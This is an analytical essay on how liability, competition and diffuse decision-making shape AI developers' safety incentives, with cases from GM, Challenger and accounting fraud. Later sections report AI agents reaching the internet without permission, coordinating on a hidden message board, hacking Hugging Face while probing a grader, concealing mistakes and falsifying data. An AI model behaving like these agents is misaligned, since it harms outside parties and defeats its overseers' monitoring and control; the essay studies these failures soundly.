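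Large asset managers have little reason to spend money pressing companies for more safety. Coffee noted that the three largest together own over 23% of large American companies but compete on low fees. State Street, one of the three, holds about 10,000 different stocks, so a penalty at any one company barely affects its portfolio.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of every developer, and the extra month is worth $600 million to the industry after allowing for the cost of delay. The fund's clients gain $30 million. If the manager charges them 0.05% of their assets a year, its income rises by $15,000 a year, which is less than it would cost to hire one expert to examine the test results.

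Google and Amazon are better placed to judge those results, because both build AI models themselves and have billions invested in Anthropic. Google in particular would suffer if an accident at Anthropic turned the public against AI. But their shares in Anthropic carry almost no votes, and Google also competes for the customers Anthropic would lose during a delay.

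## Competition between developers and the cost of delay

Race pressure is the value a developer expects to lose by being later than its rivals. It is separate from the cost of receiving revenue later, which a company with no rivals would also bear. Suppose a new model will win contracts worth $5 billion. A monopolist that launches a month late still wins all of them, and the delay costs it about $40 million at an interest rate of 10% a year. If the developer has a rival that launches first and permanently takes a fifth of the contracts, the delay costs the developer another $1 billion.

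Bills can also push a company to launch sooner. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, put Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases at $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, and much of that falls due whether or not a new model is on sale. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised boards to find out how a 90-day delay would affect cash, customer obligations and pay before they approve a launch. If a law made every developer wait a month, these costs would remain, but most of the pressure to beat competitors would disappear because nobody would get ahead.

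### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a simple model of race pressure. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Giving up 0.1 of safety raises a team's score as much as gaining 0.1 of capability. The probability that the winner's AI works safely equals the winner's safety level, so a winner at 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

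In the model, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team's "enmity" measures how much it minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level slightly, it becomes more likely to win, but its AI becomes more dangerous if it does. The two effects balance when

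safety level = μ / (enmity × number of teams)

or at total safety if the formula gives more than 1. More teams make each one less safe, because a team that probably won't win has less to lose from a dangerous AI. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
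| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in this model. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to keep up. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader is only as safe as its lead allows. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.3 means a safety level of 0.3. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI teams knew very little about their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers can compare their models with everything their rivals have released, so they are probably closer to the bottom row of the table.

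Adding competitors can reduce the danger. If teams know only their own capability and μ is 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams cut safety in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

The percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, because the model assumes one race with one winner, while real developers launch several AI models a year and can recover from being late. The model also leaves out courts and treats each team as a single person.

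### What a month costs in the running example

Suppose the extra month of testing costs the developer 0.1% of its value, and the developer is worth $850 billion, about as much as OpenAI in August 2026. The company loses $850 million, and the employee who owns 0.01% of it loses $85,000. The month saves the company $100 million in expected liability and the employee $10,000, so both should want to launch without the extra month.

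| What could change the decision | Where waiting breaks even |
|---|---|
| A lower cost of delay | $100 million, or 0.012% of the company's value |
| A larger liability, with no insurance | $85 billion |
| A larger liability, if an insurer pays half and ignores testing | $170 billion |
| A career penalty for the employee with 0.01% | $7.5 million |
| A career penalty for a founder with 10% | $7.5 billion |

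Insurance makes very little difference when the delay costs $850 million, because the company launches with or without it. A policy that pays half of the liability, on terms that don't depend on testing, changes the decision only if the delay costs between $50 million and $100 million.

The 0.1% is an assumption that nobody outside a developer can check. But the break-even point of $100 million is low for a company of this size. By Rijo's figures, Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $5.7 billion a month, so a delay would cost it $100 million if it lost 1.8% of one month's revenue. The loss in profit would be smaller, since serving fewer customers takes less computing power, but larger if the customers stayed away for years.

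Sales also seem to depend on how a developer's models compare with its rivals'. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second and 47% from the second to the third. Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown partly on a period when its models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and other developers, though a quiet summer may also have contributed.

### What developers say about their rivals

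EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He also reads it as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its AI can take over the work of improving AI. If AI doing this work makes research twice as fast, a month's delay will leave a developer twice as far behind as it would otherwise.

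A prospectus is written for investors, who want to hear that the company won't fall behind, so it may understate what Anthropic would give up for safety. But Anthropic's safety policy has moved in the same direction. On February 24, 2026, the company removed its commitment to pause if its safeguards fell short. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral promises no longer made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it led the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. This resembles the race model, in which only a team with a clear lead can be safe without falling behind.

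The new policy also lets Anthropic argue that a model adds little risk because rivals' systems are already dangerous. Sharma noted that if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on that argument, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. OpenAI had adopted a similar clause in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its older charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI instead promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it.

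Testing has also become shorter. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. The reduction in testing time therefore doesn't measure how much safety was lost.

### When OpenAI stopped anyway

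If race pressure always won, no developer would slow down while its rivals carried on. OpenAI did so twice in 2026.

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have critical cyber capabilities. Its own safety framework therefore required it to slow development. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the company's latest models intended for release, during which it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring alone required roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and OpenAI wrote that the tougher security had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never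 before paused development over safety.

The second pause lasted from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it happened because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models.

Anthropic didn't join the first pause. Days before OpenAI announced it, Anthropic had said that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI therefore accepted some risk of falling behind its closest rival, but both pauses were short, and OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout. If delay costs 0.1% of the company's value per month, two weeks would cost about $400 million, far too little to be noticeable in a valuation that rose by hundreds of billions of dollars by November.

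It's hard to tell whether liability played any part in the pause. OpenAI cited security and alignment, and California didn't sue until November. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, suggested to Axios that more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause. If he is right, competition also gave OpenAI a reason to be careful, because developers compete for researchers as well as customers.

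Anthropic told investors that it had delayed training a new base model for more than a month to make its models harder to steal. Because a stolen model could end up with a rival, the delay protected Anthropic's lead as well as the public.

### If every developer faces the same liability

Liability may not be enough even if it binds all developers and so needn't put a careful one behind. To see why, suppose that two developers in the running example each face an $850 million cost of delay, of which $800 million is business that would go to the other and $50 million is impatience. The table shows how one of them fares, compared with what happens if both launch.

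| | Rival launches | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Developer launches | $0 | Gains $800 million |
| Developer waits | Loses $750 million | Gains $50 million |

Both developers would be better off if both waited, but each does better by launching, whatever the other does, even though both face the same $10 billion liability. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios applied to the industry in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Liability alone would make them wait only if it were at least $85 billion. A rule requiring both to wait would leave both better off at any liability above $5 billion.

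That helps explain why people who run AI developers have asked for outside help. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the signatories. The statement admitted that no company or country would slow down alone, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A former Microsoft executive replied that the companies "could just stop". OpenAI's pauses give that reply some support, at least for stops of a couple of weeks.

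A large enough liability could make competing teams more careful without a rule. Armstrong and colleagues left liability out of their model, but it is easy to add. If five teams don't know their own or each other's capability, and a team that causes a disaster must also pay as much as a successful AI is worth, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 10%. If insurers pay half and ignore how careful the teams are, it falls only to 27%, so insurance matters a good deal in this version. The liability has such a large effect because it equals the value of a successful AI. In the running example, the liability is $10 billion, while the company is worth $850 billion.

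### Customers who want a safer product

Race pressure would be weaker if customers rewarded a developer for testing longer. Rijo counts more than 1,900 Anthropic customers that each spend over $1 million a year, and a bank or hospital may well prefer a supplier that doesn't rush. Dario Amodei has argued that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. In the running example, the developer would break even by waiting if it won back $750 million of the $850 million through a reputation for careful testing.

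Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's talk of slowing down had worried some of the start-ups that buy from them. A start-up that builds its product on Claude may care more about getting the next model soon than about a 1% risk to strangers. Buyers who are cautious can't see the developer's testing. Sharma recommended that companies buying AI negotiate a right to be told when promised protections change. This would help, but mainly with protections that the developer had written down.

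### Fear of an accident that ends the company

A developer might also take more care because it fears that one accident could destroy it, and reducing that risk can be worth more than the delay costs. If the accident in the running example would wipe out all $850 billion of the company's value, cutting its chance from 2% to 1% saves an expected $8.5 billion, ten times the cost of a month's delay. Even if only one such accident in ten destroyed the company, the expected saving would still cover the cost of the delay, before counting any liability.

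Insurance barely affects this incentive, because a liability policy pays the victims and doesn't give shareholders back their company. It also matters little that a company can't pay more than its assets, since the shareholders already stand to lose their whole stake.

But falling behind a rival may also look fatal to a developer. If a month of testing cuts the chance of ruin from an accident by one percentage point but raises the chance of ruin from losing to a rival by the same amount, the company's overall risk of ruin doesn't fall. A developer that has promised to spend $895 billion on computing has good reason to fear losing. The testing may also achieve less than the developer hopes. Nolan reported Anthropic's warning that its models were getting better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result."

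A company's leaders may disagree about whether an accident or falling behind competitors is the greater danger. The law can make accidents more expensive, but it does little to reduce the fear of falling behind.

### Rivals that the law doesn't reach

American liability law doesn't bind every competitor equally. Someone harmed by a foreign developer's model can often sue in an American court if the company does business there, but may struggle to collect. Collecting is even harder when the developer has published the model for anyone to run, because the person running it may be the only one the victim can reach. Axios noted that US developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead. In June, Anthropic said it would support a pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms, according to Fortune (2026).

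The race model gives some idea of how much an outsider matters. The table again assumes five teams and a liability as large as the prize, but varies how many teams would have to pay it.

| Teams that would have to pay | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One of five | 51% |
| Four of five | 19% |
| All five | 10% |

Making only one of the five teams liable does little for safety and mostly lowers that team's chance of winning, from 20% to 7%. Exempting one team while the other four are liable does much less damage. The exempt team's chance of winning rises from 20% to 32%, but it also chooses a safety level of 0.64, compared with 0.4 when no team is liable, because its rivals no longer cut safety to beat it.

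So a liability rule can still work if it covers most of the leading developers and the liability is large. It also matters how far behind a developer outside the rule is. If the nearest foreign rival is six months behind, an American developer that spends an extra month on testing is still five months ahead. But it may launch early anyway if another American company is only two weeks behind.

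## Decisions spread over many people

Founders and chief executives feel pressure from rivals most directly, because they set the launch date. But a model's safety also depends on hundreds of smaller choices by other people, such as which tests to run and which odd results to report. Decision-making is diffuse when no single person chooses the level of safety, or when nobody can show afterwards who did.

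The term covers three separate problems. Each person may have only a slight effect on the risk. A warning may never reach anyone with the power to act on it. After an accident, investigators may be unable to tell whose choice led to it. In the model of one person's choice, the incentive to take care is −p′(e) × [s(1 − k)L + R], and each problem weakens a different part of it.

| What is spread out | What it weakens in the model |
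|---|---|
| Influence over the risk | −p′(e), which becomes tiny for each person |
| Knowledge of the risk | −p′(e) as the person in charge estimates it |
| Blame | R, the career penalty |

None of them reduces s or L, because an employee's shares lose value no matter who was at fault.

### Twenty dropped tests

Suppose the extra month of testing consists of twenty tests, each assigned to a different employee. Each employee has a decent reason to skip theirs. One test has never found anything, and another needs chips that a different team has booked. Each test lowers the chance of an accident by a twentieth of a percentage point, so nobody would call it reckless to skip one. If all twenty employees skip theirs, the chance rises from 1% to 2%.

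Each dropped test adds $5 million to the company's expected liability, and an employee who owns 0.01% of the company bears $500 of that. If the employee would pay $2,000 to avoid an argument with the boss over the test, the employee lets it go. An employee with the same stake who was in charge of all twenty tests would insist on them, because a single argument would save her $10,000. Dividing up the work weakens care here only because each employee would still have to go through a whole argument to save one test. If each would pay only $100 to avoid that argument, all twenty employees would insist on their tests.

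In this example, an insurer that pays half of the liability and ignores testing doesn't change anyone's decision. Each of the twenty still gives in, with $250 at stake instead of $500, and the employee in charge of everything still insists, with $5,000 at stake. She would give in only if the insurer paid more than 80%.

The result is very different if the tests overlap. Suppose a single fault accounts for the extra risk, and any one of the twenty tests would catch it. An employee then has $10,000 at stake only if everyone else skips their tests. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If everyone reasons alike, each person skips just often enough that running the test and skipping it are equally attractive. With two people, there is a 4% chance that both skip. With twenty, the chance that all of them skip is 18%, and it rises to 38% if an insurer pays half of the liability and ignores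 testing.

Insurance also matters more when blame is hard to trace, because a manager who doesn't expect to be blamed would lose money mainly through shares. The manager with 0.01% of the company who would lose $5 million in future earnings after an accident would accept a delay costing the company up to $600 million. If investigators could connect the accident to that manager only one time in twenty, the expected career loss from an accident would fall to $250,000, and the highest delay cost the manager would accept would fall to $125 million. Insurance that pays half of the liability would lower that limit to $75 million, a cut of 40%. When blame is certain, the same insurance cuts the limit by only 8%. So spreading decisions over many people doesn't always support the view that insurance hardly matters.

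### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) sold small cars with an ignition switch that turned too easily. If a driver's leg knocked a heavy key chain, the switch could slip out of position, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. Buell (2017), in *Criminally Bad Management*, put the likely death toll at 124. The problem affected about 2.6 million cars, and GM took 11 years to act on it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*.

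GM hired a former federal prosecutor, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 people and reviewed 41 million documents. The engineers knew the engines stalled but didn't realise that a stall would disable the airbags, so they treated the stalling as an inconvenience to customers. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) quotes Valukas's conclusion that cost stood in the way of a fix because the problem was classified this way. If GM had called the fault a safety defect, the same costs would not have mattered.

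Several committees considered fixes between 2004 and 2006, without any urgency. Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, described two of them, CPIT and VAPIR, which reviewed changes to cars already in production. GM had put engineers from different vehicle systems on VAPIR so that somebody would notice when a fault in one part affected another, but everyone missed the connection in this case.

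Other people at GM each knew part of the problem. Its lawyers were tracking lawsuits over the crashes. The engineer responsible for the switch corrected its design but didn't document the change, although company policy required him to, and later claimed to have forgotten about it. GM's investigators therefore didn't know that older and newer cars had different switches, and they never compared the two. An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer finally did, as Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* recounts. Nobody told GM's general counsel, its most senior lawyer, about the problem.

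According to Buell, GM faced nearly nine years of lawsuits without finding and fixing the fault. The people handling the claims could not redesign the switch. Higher liability costs would have given the engineers little extra reason to act as long as they thought the fault was only a nuisance. However, a lawsuit helped uncover the danger by producing the comparison that GM's own investigators had failed to make, though this came far too late for many drivers.

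Assigning blame was just as hard. GM staff joked about the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees that somebody should do something, and the "GM salute", in which people cross their arms and point at the colleagues on either side. Valukas wrote that "determining the identity of any actual decision-maker was impenetrable", according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*.

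GM still dismissed 15 people. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress that they had either known about the problem and done nothing, or moved too slowly to fix it. Fortune's *Barra focuses testimony on GM changes* (2014) reported that Diana DeGette, a member of the committee, doubted that only 15 people were responsible. R was real for those 15, but it came years after the choices it might have influenced.

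Blaming confusion can also be convenient for a company, because it spares the people at the top. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, thought Valukas had been too kind to GM. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* objected that he had interviewed nobody about the 2001 decision to use the weaker switch. The group also wrote in a letter (Center for Auto Safety, 2014) that GM's senior recall committees had approved a recall of two other models in May 2004 for stalling alone. If so, some senior people already knew that stalling was a safety defect while other committees were treating it as a nuisance.

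Buell saw the same pattern at the oil company BP, whose Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. Prosecutors brought manslaughter charges against two men who had been working on the rig. The courts threw out those charges. One man pleaded guilty to a pollution offence, and a jury acquitted the other of the same offence. Buell argued that more senior managers in such a company are more responsible for its priorities but know less about the particular danger. That makes it hard to find one person who knew enough and had enough authority.

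### How a departure from the rules becomes normal

GM's committees never recognised the danger, but people can also recognise one, study it carefully and gradually stop worrying about it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA.

Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the designers assumed hot gas would never damage them. It did on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. Engineers examined the damage, calculated that a ring could survive worse, and accepted the risk. When later flights came back with damaged rings and nothing else wrong, the damage began to look ordinary, and the engineers accepted more of it. The night before a launch in January 1986, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in unusually cold weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence,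 and the engineers' own managers withdrew the advice. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Vaughan had expected to find managers who knowingly broke safety rules to stay on schedule, but she concluded that they had mostly followed the rules, which allowed more and more damage over time. She called this the normalisation of deviance. It is a serious problem for deterrence, because a bigger liability gives people no more reason to wait for an extra month of testing if they believe the testing prevents nothing.

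An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If each launch carries a 2% chance of a serious accident, ten launches in a row will go well 82% of the time, compared with 90% if the chance is 1%. Someone who at first thinks the two rates are equally likely should, after ten launches without a serious accident, be only 53% confident that the true rate is 1%. But a team that has seen odd test results before each of those launches will probably have come to see them as normal.

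Engineers objected that night, so some people still recognised the risk. If managers had expected to answer personally for overruling the engineers, they might have demanded proof that the launch was safe rather than proof that it was dangerous. Penalties are more useful against normalised risks when they fall on someone who has to decide how to respond to an objection.

### Who decides at AI developers

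OpenAI divides safety decisions among several groups. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of safety leaders from across the company reviews one report on what a new model can do and another on its safeguards. The group then advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

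OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires the company to record why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what might make that judgment wrong. OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with laws in California and the European Union. The required record could help investigators trace a bad release decision. But the framework assigns legal responsibility for compliance to two companies in the OpenAI group, one American and one Irish. Seven bodies and office-holders, including the general counsel and the head of preparedness, can propose changes to the framework.

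Outsiders can find it hard to tell even which teams exist. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Other developers divide the work differently. Anthropic's 2025 scaling policy left the main judgments about risk to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework named three councils that might review the company's response to a dangerous capability. An investigator could identify the person responsible much more easily under Anthropic's arrangement.

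Most of these procedures concern the release of a finished model, but OpenAI's worst known accident happened during tests of a research model that it didn't intend to release.

### What OpenAI's staff knew before the attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. OpenAI's technical report on the attack shows that its staff had already come across parts of the problem several times.

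| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent was exchanging messages with other agents, and some agents had reached the internet without permission | Training and testing continued |
| June 27 | A security alert came from agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | Agents had taken control of an internal software server | Responders shut the server down and added protections |
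| July 7 | No new finding | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led to evidence of a link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

Each of these choices may have looked reasonable at the time. The on-call staff were dealing with one alert, and the responders in July repaired the weakness they had found. But OpenAI wrote that the people leading incident response didn't know in early July that the agents had an improvised message board, or understand its significance. More than a month earlier, an internal team had seen an agent using it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response."

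The discovery was partly luck. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had suffered a security incident, and OpenAI wrote the next day as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the incident to its own systems only on July 20, after a separate alert about activity inside them.

Much less is known about who made the decisions. OpenAI's technical report refers to on-call staff, responders and leaders without naming them. OpenAI wrote that testing resumed on July 7 but didn't identify who had authorised the tests or approved the restart. It also wrote that teams reported regularly to executives once they understood the scale of the problem, but didn't say when executives first heard about the earlier warnings.

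The outside investigation couldn't fill these gaps. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR took no payment, and the investigators reported that they had noted any material OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. But they studied the agents' behaviour, not the managers'. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to look only at July 7 to 13, which was after the warnings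 in May and June.

Lawsuits could reveal more, as one did at GM. Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena by late August, and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents. So far, though, legal claims have mostly been against companies. The nonprofits' November lawsuit, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (Platkin, Harrow and Whitmer), quoted four chief executives on the dangers of AI but named seven organisations and no individuals as defendants.

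### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's response deals with influence, knowledge and blame to different degrees. The company is expanding the automated monitoring of its models' reasoning, and it estimated that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff are also now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A similar rule would probably have stopped the test on June 27, since that alert was real. The new rule also means that a cautious employee no longer has to win an argument to stop a test, which removes much of the personal downside in the twenty-test example.

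OpenAI employees can now report any suspected case of AI misbehaviour for review. Fried and Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that those who want the company to disclose an incident can appeal to senior leaders if they are overruled. An appeal makes it harder for those leaders to claim later that they didn't know about the incident.

OpenAI promised to clarify who has the right to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart after such incidents. That suggests these rights weren't clear enough in July. Its Safety Advisory Group and the foundation's committee have reviewed the changes. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI described separate safeguards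 for research, internal use and public release. Research jobs now run offline, and a central mechanism can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This speed helps only if someone gives the order, and on June 27 the staff on duty had decided not to stop anything.

### Why blame may be easier to trace than at GM

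At AI developers, unlike at a car maker, a handful of people hold unusual power. Anthropic's seven founders control half the general votes, and OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. OpenAI's leaders stopped the company's most important work for two weeks in August, and leaders with that power can't easily blame a launch date on committees.

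AI developers also keep better records. Valukas's team had to reconstruct meetings from more than a decade earlier, whereas within weeks of the attack OpenAI gave the outside investigators over a thousand full transcripts of what its agents did and how they reasoned. But the transcripts don't show why a manager let the tests continue.

So at an AI developer, blame for the release date is probably fairly easy to trace, but blame for a missed warning is not. If the team with the odd test results asks for four more weeks and the chief executive refuses, the chief executive is responsible for that choice, but an engineer who decides that the results aren't worth reporting keeps the choice from ever reaching the chief executive. Blame must also have consequences for people before it can deter them. Founders who control the votes may keep their jobs after an accident that everyone agrees was their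 fault, in which case R is small for them.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems are taking over some of the work that liability is supposed to make safer. Anthropic estimated, using ratings from its models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised Claude.

An AI agent owns no shares and has no savings or career, so s and R are both zero. If agents were in charge of five of the twenty tests, a lawsuit would give them no reason to run those five. The law can influence agents only through the people who direct them, train them or decide how much to rely on them.

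If agents replace large teams, some people could become more careful. An employee who supervises agents running all twenty tests is in the same position as the employee who was in charge of everything. She has $10,000 at stake instead of $500, and needs only one argument with her boss to protect it. Fewer people will influence the risk, each will have more influence over it, and it will be easier to work out whom to blame.

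But she also has to know what the agents have done. Spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files in the Hugging Face case would take a person about five working weeks. The agents' own account of their work may be unreliable. Fried and Sabin reported that while OpenAI was training its GPT-5.6 Sol model, models tried to conceal mistakes and made up missing data. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A supervisor could sign off on twenty tests without realising that an agent had skipped five of them.

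Agents do respond to some consequences. The ones that attacked Hugging Face seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI's automated scorer would grade their work. Many of them recognised the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. A developer that fears liability can change what it rewards in training, much as a liable employer can change what it pays its staff for. That gives the people who design the training and grading a large influence over safety, including over tests they will never see. Greater liability may make them want to check the agents' work more carefully, but the work will still be as hard to check.

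## What happens to executives' careers after misconduct

The career penalty, R in the model of one person's choice, applies to the manager who supervises an AI agent, since the agent has no career to lose. The company may dismiss the manager, who then forfeits any unvested stock. The next employer may pay less, and other companies may drop the manager from their boards. A regulator or court may bar the manager from running a listed company, and former colleagues may stop returning the manager's calls.

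Liability insurance doesn't cover damage to an executive's career. If an insurer covers half of a $10 billion judgment, shareholders lose $5 billion less, but the chief executive still led a company that hurt people. Insurance can protect the chief executive's career only indirectly, if the board is more forgiving of an accident that costs shareholders less.

### After accounting fraud

The most detailed evidence comes from accounting fraud, because American regulators publish the names of the people they blame. *The consequences to managers for financial misrepresentation* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) follows all 2,206 people whom the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Justice Department held responsible in 788 cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the enforcement period, 93% had lost their jobs, most of them explicitly fired. About 28% faced criminal charges and penalties,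 including prison sentences averaging 4.3 years.

*Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?* (Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal, 2020) finds much milder consequences in the years after 2003. It estimates what top managers gained from misreporting and lost when it came to light, and finds that 32.9% gained more than they lost. A 2018 draft, which covered 499 people at 227 companies, found that only 39% lost their jobs over the misconduct. Of those, 64% found new work, usually at small private companies.

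The two studies differ mainly in whom they count. Regulators had named everyone in the first sample, but only 37 of the 499 people in the second. Investors had sued another 253, and courts had thrown out about half of those suits. The remaining 209 were chief executives and finance chiefs whose companies had corrected their accounts and seen their share prices fall sharply. Amiram and colleagues assumed that these executives were responsible, but some may have done nothing wrong. The study also left out anyone under investigation by the Justice Department, who would probably have suffered most. In the published version, only 8.1% of the people the SEC had named ended up better off.

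A sample of people whom regulators named can also exaggerate the career penalty. Regulators prefer cases they can win, and a company that wants lenient treatment has a reason to fire someone and give regulators the evidence. Some people may therefore be in the sample partly because they had already lost their jobs.

Studies that start from companies instead of named people have produced mixed results. *Management Turnover and Governance Changes following the Revelation of Fraud* (Agrawal, Jaffe and Karpoff, 1999) found little sign of unusual turnover among senior managers or directors after allowing for other differences between companies. Desai, Hogan and Wilkins (2006), cited by Amiram and colleagues, found forced departures and poor job prospects after companies corrected their accounts. *A Changing of the Guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) found that chief executives and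 finance chiefs were more than twice as likely to leave after a serious correction as their counterparts at similar companies.

A study that tracks only a company's top posts can miss the person responsible. If a sales manager invents orders and loses her job, a study of chief executives will not count her departure. Such a study can also count a chief executive's exit as a punishment when it wasn't one. Karpoff and colleagues gave the example of Boston Scientific, a medical device maker. The SEC brought a proceeding over an overstatement by the company's Japanese subsidiary but disciplined nobody. The founder stepped down as chief executive around that time, but Karpoff and colleagues found no evidence that the two events were related.

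All these figures describe people whose companies' misconduct, or suspected misconduct, came to light. Someone still deciding whether to commit fraud also has to consider the chance that it will go undetected. Amiram and colleagues used an estimate that 31% of frauds come to light. At that rate, the chance of losing one's job is about 12% if companies dismiss 39% of the people involved in detected frauds, and only 29% even if they dismiss 93%.

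The 2018 draft also shows that insurance could cover only a small part of an executive's loss. On average, the 499 people lost $18.1 million on their shares and $9.3 million in future earnings, before counting pay from new jobs. In the older fraud cases, legal penalties made up less than a tenth of the fall in company value. If the same was true here, penalties accounted for about $1.6 million of the average loss on shares. Insurance that paid half of those penalties would have saved each executive about $800,000 on average, or 3% of the average total cost of $26.7 million.

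### Finding another job

The law can raise the career penalty for misconduct without increasing anyone's liability. A study by Denton Collins and three other accounting professors, summarised in the magazine CFO, compared 167 companies that corrected their profits downward before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 with 197 that did so afterwards. The act made chief executives and finance chiefs personally answerable for their company's accounts. Companies fired finance chiefs at much the same rate before and after the act, but those fired afterwards found it much harder to get a comparable job. The share who became a finance chief or better at another company within four years fell from 37% to 17%.

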